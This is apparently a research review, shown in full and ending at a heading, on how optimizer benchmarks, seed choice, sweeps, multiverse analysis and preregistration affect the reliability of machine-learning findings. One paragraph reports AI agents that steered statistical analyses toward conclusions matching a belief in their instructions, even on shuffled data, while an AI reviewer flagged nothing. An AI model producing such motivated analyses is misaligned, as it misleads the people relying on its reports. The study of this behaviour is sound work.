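*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of the scaling exponent $\gamma$ as low as 0.05 for language models. At $\gamma = 0.05$, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute, and a poorly chosen learning rate can easily raise AdamW's loss by 2%.

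Several papers had claimed that their optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that AdamW itself could be made up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe for a model with about 100 million weights.

They then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, and tuned each separately. Starting from published settings, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for models with 130, 300 and 520 million weights and for training lengths of one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per weight. They extrapolated the settings for models with 1.2 billion weights from those of the smaller models.

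No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The fastest were matrix-based, meaning they transform a layer's whole gradient matrix instead of rescaling each weight's gradient separately, as Adam does. Muon, for example, makes the update equally strong in all directions the matrix acts on. The speedups of Muon and SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, Muon's average benchmark score was 66.98% and AdamW's was 67.15%.

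Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Doubling SOAP's best learning rate eliminated its lead over Mars, a variant of AdamW.

The ranking also depended on when the optimizers were compared. Their loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate decayed, so comparing them mid-run could give the wrong ranking. Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times.

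Even the order of the training data could affect the baseline. The paper that introduced the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but its code did not fully shuffle the data, and AdamW worked best there with a much lower learning rate than it does on shuffled data. With full shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models with under 500 million weights.

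Batch size probably explains another disagreement. Semenov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar benchmark and found that Mars beat Muon. Their most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Mars reduces the noise in the gradient, which should matter most when batches are small.

### Why the speedup shrank

Qiu and colleagues argue that the gains shrink with model size only when researchers scale the settings incorrectly. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million weights. For larger models, they set each layer's learning rate using a theory of very wide networks and reduced the weight decay in proportion to width. Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. When they copied the settings unchanged to larger models,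 the advantage quickly disappeared.

As a check, they doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models. None of these changes improved the loss for AdamW or the other three optimizers, so the gain does not seem to come from a weak baseline.

Weight decay may account for part of the conflict with Wen and colleagues. In standard implementations, each update shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, and Qiu and colleagues found that this product should fall as the network gets wider. With AdamW this happens automatically, because its best learning rate $\eta$ also falls with width. Muon's best learning rate for hidden layers stays about the same, so $\lambda$ has to fall. Wen and colleagues readjusted only the learning rate when they scaled Muon up, although their largest model was three times as wide as their smallest.

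They did this because one value of weight decay had worked well in all their smaller models, where working well meant a loss within 0.0064 of the best. By the formula above, that difference is equivalent to about 4% of the compute. AdamW was also the only optimizer whose extrapolated settings they checked with a full sweep at 1.2 billion weights. If the extrapolation worked less well for Muon, their estimate of Muon's speedup would be too low.

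In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) also found that weight decay was part of the problem. Many layers in a transformer are followed by normalization, so their output depends almost entirely on the direction of the weight matrix and hardly at all on its norm. The larger the norm, the less an update of a given size turns the matrix. Weight decay limits the norm and so controls how fast the matrix turns. Their new method, Hyperball, controls the turning directly by fixing the norm of each matrix and each update.

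At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with ordinary weight decay again gained only about 10% over AdamW. With Hyperball it gained 20–30%, and the gain grew with longer training. Some of that gain may come from Hyperball rather than Muon, since Hyperball helps Adam too. On a public benchmark, AdamW took 5,625 updates to bring the loss below 3.28, and Adam with Hyperball took 4,875. Muon took 3,325 with or without Hyperball.

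Other protocols give still larger gains. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon across most training lengths. Very large batches might increase Muon's advantage further. Qiu and colleagues regard their 1.4 as a lower bound because they used batches of only about 120,000 tokens, but they did not test larger ones.

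An optimizer's time saving is also smaller than its token saving if each update takes longer. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, gives the example of a matrix-based optimizer that needs 20% fewer tokens but makes each update 5% slower. Such an optimizer would finish about 16% sooner. With the same slowdown, one that needs 5% fewer tokens would save almost no time.

The largest comparison in the Hyperball study used models with 8 billion weights trained on 159 billion tokens. Muon with Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. But the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so the difference could come partly from better settings for Muon.

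## How seeds and unreported choices turn noise into findings

If a researcher tries several seeds, tasks or measures and reports the one that looks best, random variation between runs can look like a finding, even when every setting is sensible.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop and what to exclude. To show how much these decisions matter, they played students either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song. When they adjusted for the age of the students' fathers, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

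They also simulated experiments in which no effect existed, so that a single planned test would give a false positive 5% of the time. These are the rates when the researcher has some freedom:

| What the researcher can do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations to each group of 20 if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender or not | 11.7% |
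| Run three conditions and leave one out or not | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

In another simulation, the researcher started with 10 observations per group and tested again after each new pair, stopping at a significant result or at 50 per group. This gave a false positive 22% of the time. Adding seeds to a training experiment until a difference becomes significant raises the false positive rate in the same way.

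If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Tests on the same data overlap, so each added test raises the false-positive rate less than an independent test would. Three independent tests would give a rate of 14%, compared with 9.5% for the three related tests in the first row of the table.

Picking the best run also inflates the measured effect. The best of 10 normally distributed results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If a network's test accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 10 runs will typically reach about 86%. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a milder form of this "seed hacking", in which a researcher runs a method ten times and reports the best three. The average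 of those three is still about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean.

### Why no bad faith is needed

According to Simmons and colleagues, the problem arises because the best choice is often unclear and researchers want a significant result, not because they are dishonest. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that the problem can arise even if the researcher runs only one test.

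Let $y$ be the data and $\varphi$ the choices that define an analysis. If the researcher fixes $\varphi$ in advance, the test $T(y; \varphi)$ has its stated false-positive rate, such as 5%. But if the researcher looks at the data before choosing, the test becomes $T(y; \varphi(y))$, and different data would have led to a different test. The 5% rate no longer applies, because the false-positive rate now depends on all the tests the researcher would have run on other data.

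Suppose a researcher expects dropout to make a network generalize sooner. The accuracy curves look the same with and without dropout, but the test loss starts to fall earlier with it. The researcher decides that loss is the more sensitive measure and tests only the loss. This is a reasonable decision, but if the accuracy curves had differed instead, the researcher would have had an equally good reason to choose accuracy.

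Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, observed this process in AI agents that analysed survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. All the agents were instructed to analyse the data rigorously, but some agents' instructions also described a pro-immigration belief and others' an anti-immigration one. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly the same in the first round but then diverged, and the choice of the final model widened the gap. The groups reached opposing conclusions even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

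Reading the reports would not have exposed the problem. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the analyses. Most of the human reviewers agreed with the AI reviewer on 78% of a sample of 40 analyses.

### Choices in toy experiments

Toy runs take little compute, so a researcher can do many of them before drawing a figure. Four choices can then make an effect look sharper or more general than it is.

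One unreported choice is which seed a figure shows. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of many sizes to count and add, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer sequences than they had trained on. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalized well and one that did poorly. When they plotted accuracy against model size for a single seed, the shape of the curve depended on the seed. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 had a sudden jump, while the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight. On the addition task, accuracy averaged over all seeds changed more gradually.

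The size of the task or dataset matters too. Long grokking delays are typical near the smallest dataset that allows generalization, so a researcher who looks for the most dramatic curve will tend to choose a dataset close to that size. Seeds also seem to matter most near such boundaries. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) repeated ten grokking setups with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the time to generalize was typically 8% of the mean, but 18% in a setup near the boundary between grokking and not grokking.

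Stopping training too early can make a network that is slow to generalize look like one that never will. Kataria counted a network as not grokking if it had not generalized within 150,000 updates, and near the boundary the seed could determine whether it generalized in time. Stopping early can also hide a later decline, as it did in the first study of in-context learning in small transformers.

The threshold for success is often arbitrary. If Ootani had required 80% accuracy instead of 70%, the success rate at the best weight decay would have dropped from 90% to 70%. A threshold can also make a gradual change look abrupt, but this does not explain the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, because the clusters remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

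Four task sizes, three stopping times, three thresholds and ten seeds give 360 possible figures. Many of them would look alike, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell how it compares with the rest.

### Three findings that did not hold up

Ootani, an independent researcher, came close to publishing three such findings. Early runs of the small transformer suggested that it could not learn $(ab + cd)$ mod 10, that the number of processor threads affected grokking, and that running on a GPU suppressed it. After comparing many seeds, Ootani rejected all three and attributed them to the choice of seed.

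An unlucky seed does not explain the first finding, because the model failed with all ten seeds at low coverage. The paper attributes the model's later success to more training examples in one passage and to stronger weight decay in another. Either way, the supposed limit held only under certain training conditions.

The other two findings do look like noise. Changing the number of threads changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, and rounding makes the order matter. In float32, $(1 + 10^8) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^8 - 10^8)$ gives 1. The early runs had suggested a drop from 95% to 55%. (The paper calls these figures success rates, but a single run cannot have a success rate of 55%, so they may be accuracies.)

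To test the effect, Ootani trained the model on addition modulo 10 with 300 seeds, once with one thread and once with four. The two runs in each pair had the same initial weights, training examples and batch order. These are the numbers of seeds with each outcome:

| | Success with four threads | Failure with four threads |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one thread | 53 | 21 |
| Failure with one thread | 28 | 198 |

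Changing the thread count altered the outcome for 49 seeds. With seed 132, accuracy rose from 25% to 100%, and with seed 57 it fell from 80% to zero. Either seed alone would have made a convincing figure. But the total number of successes rose only from 74 to 81.

McNemar's test, which suits paired outcomes like these, uses only the 49 seeds whose outcomes changed. If the thread count has no effect on average, each change is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 happens 39% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with one thread minus the rate with four threads is −6.9 to +2.2 percentage points, which rules out a 40-point effect but not a small one.

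The GPU comparison used 100 seeds and stronger weight decay. The model succeeded with 86 seeds on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 seeds had different outcomes on the two processors.

These changes are frequent even compared with those from a new seed. Switching to the GPU changed the outcome 19% of the time, while two unrelated runs with success rates of 86% and 85% would differ about 25% of the time. Changing the thread count changed the outcome 16% of the time, compared with 38% for unrelated runs. Publishing the seed is therefore not enough for others to reproduce an individual run of this model. Ootani does not establish whether larger models are as sensitive.

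### What ten seeds can establish

Success rates from a few seeds are very imprecise. If a proportion $\hat p$ of $n$ runs succeed, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a 95% interval, $z = 1.96$. Some examples:

| Successful runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
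|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |

Ten seeds are enough to tell a setup that almost always works from one that almost never does, but too few to detect most smaller differences. If one setup succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and another in 3 of 10, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.18, so the two could easily have the same true success rate. A difference of 8 to 2 would be significant, with a p-value of 0.02.

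When the result is a score rather than a success rate, the number of seeds needed depends on how much the score varies between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks comparing training recipes and building five new datasets to improve accuracy. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect they had been interpreting.

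To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes 90% of the time, at the 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points, their largest effect (6.3 points) would need about 11 seeds per recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could not afford either. The numbers are rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of $\sigma$, and two similar scores with one much lower do not look like a normal distribution.

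### Seed variance in ordinary training

Three studies from 2021 measured how much the results of ordinary networks vary. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. The standard deviation of the accuracy was only 0.23 points, but accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a difference large enough to support a publication. Few researchers would try 10,000 seeds on purpose, but Picard worried that every small change to a model also produces a new random run, so researchers who repeatedly adjust a model and keep what works are searching over seeds without noticing.

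Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time. The initial weights, the data order, random changes to the images and rounding differences in the GPU software each gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.22 to 0.25 points on CIFAR-10. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest step float32 allows produced nearly as much variation. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 10 points after three epochs but by only 0.1 points at the end. Training can greatly amplify tiny differences, which would explain why the thread count mattered in Ootani's runs.

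The choice of data can matter more than any of these. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) used 200 seeds for each source of variation on five tasks, and also drew new training and test sets from the available data. This resampling caused the most variance, generally more than twice as much as the initial weights, while hyperparameter search caused about as much as the initial weights. The total variation was about as large as typical published improvements. A toy experiment that changes the seed but keeps the same training examples can therefore understate the uncertainty.

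More recent measurements suggest that a language model's average loss usually varies little between seeds. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), five initializations of a model with 5.5 million weights gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent except in two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training.

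Stable averages can hide large differences between models. In the PolyPythias runs, models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues found larger differences when they reset the last layers of a 500-million-weight language model and retrained it with 80 seeds. When 10% of the training data were multiple-choice questions, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero.

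Occasionally a whole run fails. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of a small language model, trained with an ordinary recipe, that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, but the other three ended worse, at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. If three in eight runs fail, a researcher who trains three seeds will see no failure about a quarter of the time.

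## Sweeps and multiverse analysis

Running more seeds shows how much a result varies at one combination of settings, but not whether it would hold at another. To find out, researchers have to vary the settings too. Most already do this when they tune a network, but they look for the best score and discard the other runs. To map where an effect occurs and where it doesn't, they need to keep every run.

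### From tuning to mapping

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) contains a small map of this kind. It covers eight values of weight decay, with ten seeds each, on modular arithmetic with modulus 97:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Average steps to generalize | – | – | 12,700 | 4,900 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 43,667 | – |

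A researcher tuning for speed would report only $\lambda = 1$. The whole table shows that grokking was reliable only at weight decays between 0.1 and 1, and that raising the weight decay from 1 to 2 made it rare and slow.

The lower limit is less certain. If the delay is proportional to $1/\lambda$, as the paper's theory predicts, runs at 0.01 would need about 127,000 steps. Their weights had hardly shrunk, so they may have ended too early.

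Shortcuts also affect what a map can show. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* mapped learning rates and weight decays using one seed and one set of initial weights for all the runs on a dataset. This leaves the borders between regions uncertain, because the seed matters most there. Once two neighbouring weight decays had failed to fit the training data, the paper also counted all the remaining values at that learning rate as failures, which is reasonable if stronger weight decay would have failed too.

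Sweep results should also include failed runs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) averages the delay only over runs that generalized, but it reports how many never did. Without that number, the average could mislead. If four runs each generalize after 100,000 steps and a fifth has not done so after 400,000, the average for the four is 100,000, but the average for all five is at least 160,000.

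Tuning can give a wrong picture of which settings work well. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) searched two settings of a simple classifier that labels breast tumours as benign or malignant. From the same starting sample, they ran one search for the best score and another that explored evenly, each trying 23 more combinations. The search for the best score seemed to find a single good region, but the even search showed that this region was part of a long plateau, where almost any value of one setting worked if the other changed with it. The best accuracy was similar in both searches.

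### Running every reasonable combination

A sweep usually covers a few hyperparameters. Multiverse analysis, which Steegen et al. (2016) proposed for psychology, covers every choice that could reasonably have gone another way. It has four steps:

1. List the decisions behind the result.
2. List the defensible options for each decision.
3. Combine the options, remove combinations that contradict themselves, and run the rest (or a sample of them).
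4. Report all the results, and find out which decisions change them.

Steegen et al. applied this to a study by Durante and colleagues, who had reported that the effect of fertility on women's religious and political attitudes depends on whether they are single. These are the decisions they varied for its second experiment, which had 502 participants:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
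| How to estimate the start of the next period | 3 |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether and how to exclude irregular cycles | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women unsure of their dates | 2 |

This gives 270 combinations, or 210 without the contradictory ones. The first experiment had one option fewer and 120 valid combinations.

Durante and colleagues had found a significant effect on religiosity in the first experiment, with a p-value of 0.012. Only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result. In the second experiment, 88 of the 210 did.

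For social attitudes in the second experiment, about half the combinations gave a significant result, and one decision explained most of the variation in which ones did. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was almost always significant when the analysis counted these women as single, and never significant when it counted them as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. suggest rewriting the question, which would remove the ambiguity and cut the number of combinations by two-thirds.

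Sweeps and multiverse analyses can examine results other than scores. *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (Wayland, Coupette and Rieck, 2024) compares the internal representations that networks learn under different settings. In one of its examples, a network designed to represent a shape's position and colour separately did so only with the right learning rate and batch normalization setting.

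### The cost of a full grid

Suppose a researcher sees a temporary dip in a network's test accuracy and wants to know how widely it occurs. Five settings with four values each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, or 10,240 runs with ten seeds each. At ten minutes per run, the sweep would take 71 days on one GPU. It would cost about a billion dollars if each run cost 100,000 dollars, Allen-Zhu's estimate for one large language-model run.

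Changing one setting at a time takes only 16 combinations, or 160 runs. But this misses interactions between settings.

Random sampling is a better compromise. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends it when there are too many combinations to run. The researcher draws 200 of the 1,024 combinations at random and runs each with a new seed. The share of runs with a dip estimates the share in the full grid to within about 7 percentage points, and this margin would hardly change if the grid were a thousand times larger.

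Every run also provides information about all five settings. Each value of weight decay appears in about 50 runs, so the researcher can compare the values, although only differences of about 20 points or more would stand out. Rare effects are easy to miss. If only 1% of combinations produced a dip, 200 random runs would include none of them 13% of the time.

Bell and colleagues reduce the number of runs further with a surrogate model, which predicts the results of combinations that nobody has run. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Let $y$ be the result of one run, measured as a deviation from the average and scaled so that results have a variance of 1. If the model assumes a correlation $\rho$ between this run and an untried combination, and there is no noise, it predicts

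$$\mu = \rho y, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \rho^2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted result and $\sigma^2$ is its remaining variance. A close neighbour with $\rho = 0.9$ has a remaining variance of 0.19, while a distant combination with $\rho = 0.1$ is still almost completely uncertain, at 0.99. A matrix version of the same formula combines multiple runs.

Bell and colleagues start with combinations spread evenly over the whole range. They fit the surrogate, choose the next batch to reduce its total uncertainty as much as possible, then refit it and repeat. Ordinary tuning would instead choose points with high predicted scores.

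Smoothness is a better assumption for test accuracy than for grokking, where raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 cut the successes from ten to three. Bell and colleagues also trained only one network per point and assumed equal noise everywhere. Near a sharp border, where results vary most across seeds, a surrogate like this could make wrong predictions with high confidence.

### An optimizer comparison that depended on the learning rate

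Bell and colleagues first applied multiverse analysis to a dispute about whether SGD with momentum generalizes better than Adam. Ashia Wilson and colleagues had reported in 2017 that it does, but two later groups found that its advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared when they also tuned Adam's $\epsilon$.

Finding one setting where Adam catches up refutes the claim that SGD always wins, but it doesn't show which optimizer wins in general. Bell and colleagues therefore varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and $\epsilon$ from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-4}$. They chose 96 points in three batches of 32. At each point, they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs and measured the difference in test accuracy between the two optimizers at the same learning rate.

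SGD did better than Adam over a wide middle range of learning rates that started at about 0.001, and Adam did better below it. Adam also seemed to do better at the highest rates, but the surrogate's predictions were less certain there. (The paper gives the upper end of the middle range as $10^{1/2}$, about 3.2, which is outside the range searched. A minus sign is probably missing, which would make it about 0.3.) The learning rate explained 99% of the variation in the difference between the optimizers, and $\epsilon$ explained almost none.

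A comparison of Adam and SGD at a single shared learning rate can favour either optimizer, depending on the rate. It is of limited use for choosing between them, because Adam usually needs a much lower learning rate than SGD. A fair comparison tunes each optimizer separately, as Wen and colleagues did in their benchmark.

The finding about $\epsilon$ may also depend on the range of values tested. Adam behaves like SGD with momentum only when $\epsilon$ is much larger than the typical gradient, and values up to 0.0001 may have been too small. Bell and colleagues accept that a more thorough search could find a modest benefit from tuning $\epsilon$.

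### Batch size and learning rate together

The second case was the large-batch generalization gap, the reported tendency of networks trained with large batches to do worse on new data. Some researchers had closed the gap by raising the learning rate along with the batch size, but others had found that this stops working beyond a certain batch size.

Bell and colleagues trained 224 networks and measured their test accuracy. They jointly varied the learning rate (0.0001 to 0.32), batch size (16 to 8,192), architecture (AlexNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-18) and dataset (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet).

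Neither learning rate nor batch size seemed to matter much separately, with correlations with test accuracy of 0.08 and −0.2, respectively. But on both CIFAR datasets, the surrogate showed a plateau where accuracy stayed high as long as the two increased together.

Averaging the results of a sweep can hide an interaction between hyperparameters. Suppose a low learning rate gives 90% accuracy with small batches and 80% with large ones, and a high learning rate gives the reverse. Both learning rates then average 85%, and so do both batch sizes, even though the right pairing gives accuracy 10 points higher than the wrong one.

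Bell and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent evidence of a large-batch gap once the learning rate is taken into account. The plateau supports this, but most of their 224 runs don't provide useful evidence. Nine runs failed to converge, and they excluded another 115 that did not reach 99% training accuracy. Of the remaining 100, 22 were on Tiny ImageNet, where no network got more than 1% of the test images right. That leaves 78 useful runs, or about 13 for each pairing of network and dataset.

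The formal test also gave weak evidence. It compared a surrogate in which the two settings act separately with one in which they interact, and the data favoured the interaction by a factor of only 1.7, or 2.9 without Tiny ImageNet. In the optimizer study, the same test gave a factor of 2,635 against an interaction between the learning rate and $\epsilon$.

The two studies and the tumour example took 1,138 GPU-hours in total and cost about 775 dollars. A full grid for the second study, with ten learning rates, ten batch sizes and one seed, would have taken 900 runs.

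### Poor options can bury a sound result

The value of a multiverse analysis depends on the options it includes. Suppose an effect appears in all 60 combinations with a workable learning rate. If the researcher adds 140 combinations with a learning rate too high for the network to learn, the effect appears in only 30% of the total and looks fragile even though it is robust.

The sociologist Katrin Auspurg made this objection to a multiverse analysis of political science by Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) summarizes her position as "robustness is better assessed with a few thoughtful models than with billions of regressions". Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, explain her reasoning. Once she specified exactly which quantity to estimate, many of the analyses were no longer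 justified, and those analyses had produced much of the variation.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the set in advance may assume away the uncertainty that the analysis should measure. They add that even in Auspurg's restricted set, over 65% of the estimates were not statistically significant. This point is weaker, because imprecise estimates can miss significance even if every analysis finds an effect of the same size.

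Researchers often disagree about which analysis choices are justified. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran multiverse analyses on the same three datasets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team found only a small association. The other objected to some of the first team's choices, made its own, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being in girls.

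The usual remedy is to justify the options before seeing the results. Steegen et al. took their options from earlier papers by the same research group where they could, and a researcher training networks could take ranges from published recipes. Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering a small set of important combinations, because choosing them is itself a researcher degree of freedom. They also want researchers to report combinations that fail to run, which published papers usually leave out.

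In Steegen et al.'s psychology example, the data were fixed and the combinations were competing ways to answer one question, so at least some of the conflicting answers had to be wrong. Training experiments have an advantage because changing a network's weight decay creates a new experiment. If a dip appears at $\lambda = 1$ and not at 0.1, both results can be correct, and the difference between them is the finding. Only choices such as the threshold for success or the measure of accuracy resemble those in the psychology example. It makes sense to treat the two kinds of choice separately, by mapping results across the training settings and checking at each point that the result holds when the measure changes.

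For the same reason, the share of combinations that show an effect is not the probability that the effect is real. A researcher can raise that share just by adding more values from the region where the effect occurs. Pooling can also reverse a comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) used 7,561 combinations of choices to find a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour. With all the results pooled, 73% of pairs of combinations led to different conclusions, compared with 68% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the method seemed worse than chance. Among circuits of the same size, the figures were 27% and 42%. Large random circuits had distorted the pooled figure, because they include every component of the network and so always lead to the same conclusion.

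A verdict can also name the conditions under which a hypothesis holds, instead of giving a percentage. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes AI agents that tested three hypotheses about brain scans in 480 combinations of analysis choices. No hypothesis held in all of them, but each held within an identifiable group of analyses, so the agents recorded all three as "qualified" rather than rejected.

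Showing readers alternative analyses seems to help them. In a 48-person experiment in *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), participants who saw a single extreme analysis relied on it too much, while those who saw several ended up closer to the middle of the range. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also warn that AI agents make it easy to generate a large multiverse and then pick the result one wants.

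### Effects confined to artificial settings

Sometimes a sweep clearly shows that an effect occurs only in settings that nobody uses in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent, grokking and lottery tickets are effects of this kind. By June 2025, the three papers that introduced these phenomena had over 7,000 citations, and more than 100 papers at each of three leading conferences in 2024 mentioned at least one of the phenomena.

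Their argument differs for each effect. Double descent in model size generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models, probably because regularization and early stopping prevent it. Grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and producing it on other data usually requires larger initial weights than normal. Lottery tickets exist, but nobody has found a practical way to identify them before training. Jonathan Frankle, who co-wrote the original lottery ticket paper, has said that researchers should no longer work on them.

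Their claim that the evidence strongly supports the lottery ticket hypothesis in general is too generous, because larger image networks had winning tickets at initialization only when trained with a low learning rate or warmup. Later work supports them on grokking, since searches in language-model pretraining have found only short lags before generalization, using looser definitions of grokking.

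Jeffares and van der Schaar distinguish narrow explanations, which account for one effect and predict nothing else, from broad theories about subjects such as optimization or generalization. They think artificial effects are still worth studying when they can refute or improve a broad theory, as double descent did for the textbook rule that test error first falls and then rises as models grow.

They also answer three objections. The first is that curiosity is reason enough, and they reply that most researchers in the field want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that researchers already know all this, but they think published papers seldom reflect it. The third is that nobody can tell in advance which explanation will be useful. They answer that such predictions, which funding agencies depend on, are noisy but better than chance.

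The third objection is the hardest to answer, as the history of the loss spikes under Adam shows. Explaining the spikes, which looked like a narrow puzzle about toy networks, led researchers to fix a rounding error in the standard cross-entropy code. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves list the early work on this error among the benefits of studying grokking. But that work began with the narrow question of why certain toy networks stop learning, and a reviewer who asked about its practical value then could easily have rejected it.

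Practical training can also come to resemble the artificial setting. Kim and colleagues trained language models repeatedly on a limited amount of text and found that they needed the strong weight decay used in toy experiments, as the theory of double descent in regression predicts. Double descent had been absent from ordinary scaling studies partly because their settings suppressed it, so knowing where it begins became useful once those settings changed.

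These examples do not overturn the main argument, because in both cases the useful part was a general mechanism, not the original curve. But they do weaken the advice to choose projects by expected usefulness. The argument remains strong for lottery tickets, where years of work have not made training cheaper.

Jeffares and van der Schaar's first practical recommendation makes sense on either view. They want researchers to establish which data, architectures and optimizers produce an effect before trying to explain it, to share code that reproduces it, and to give more credit to papers that do only this.

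## Preregistration of training experiments

Even after a thorough sweep, a researcher can decide which runs to leave out and what counts as success after seeing the results. Preregistration has the researcher make these decisions before the experiment. The researcher writes down the hypothesis, design and analysis, deposits the plan somewhere that reliably records the date, then runs the experiment and reports any departures from the plan.

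Psychologists took up preregistration during their replication crisis. In a large replication project from 2015, 97% of the original studies had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites later evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than others. This is consistent with preregistration preventing false positives, although researchers who choose to preregister may also differ in other ways.

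### A registration for a grokking claim

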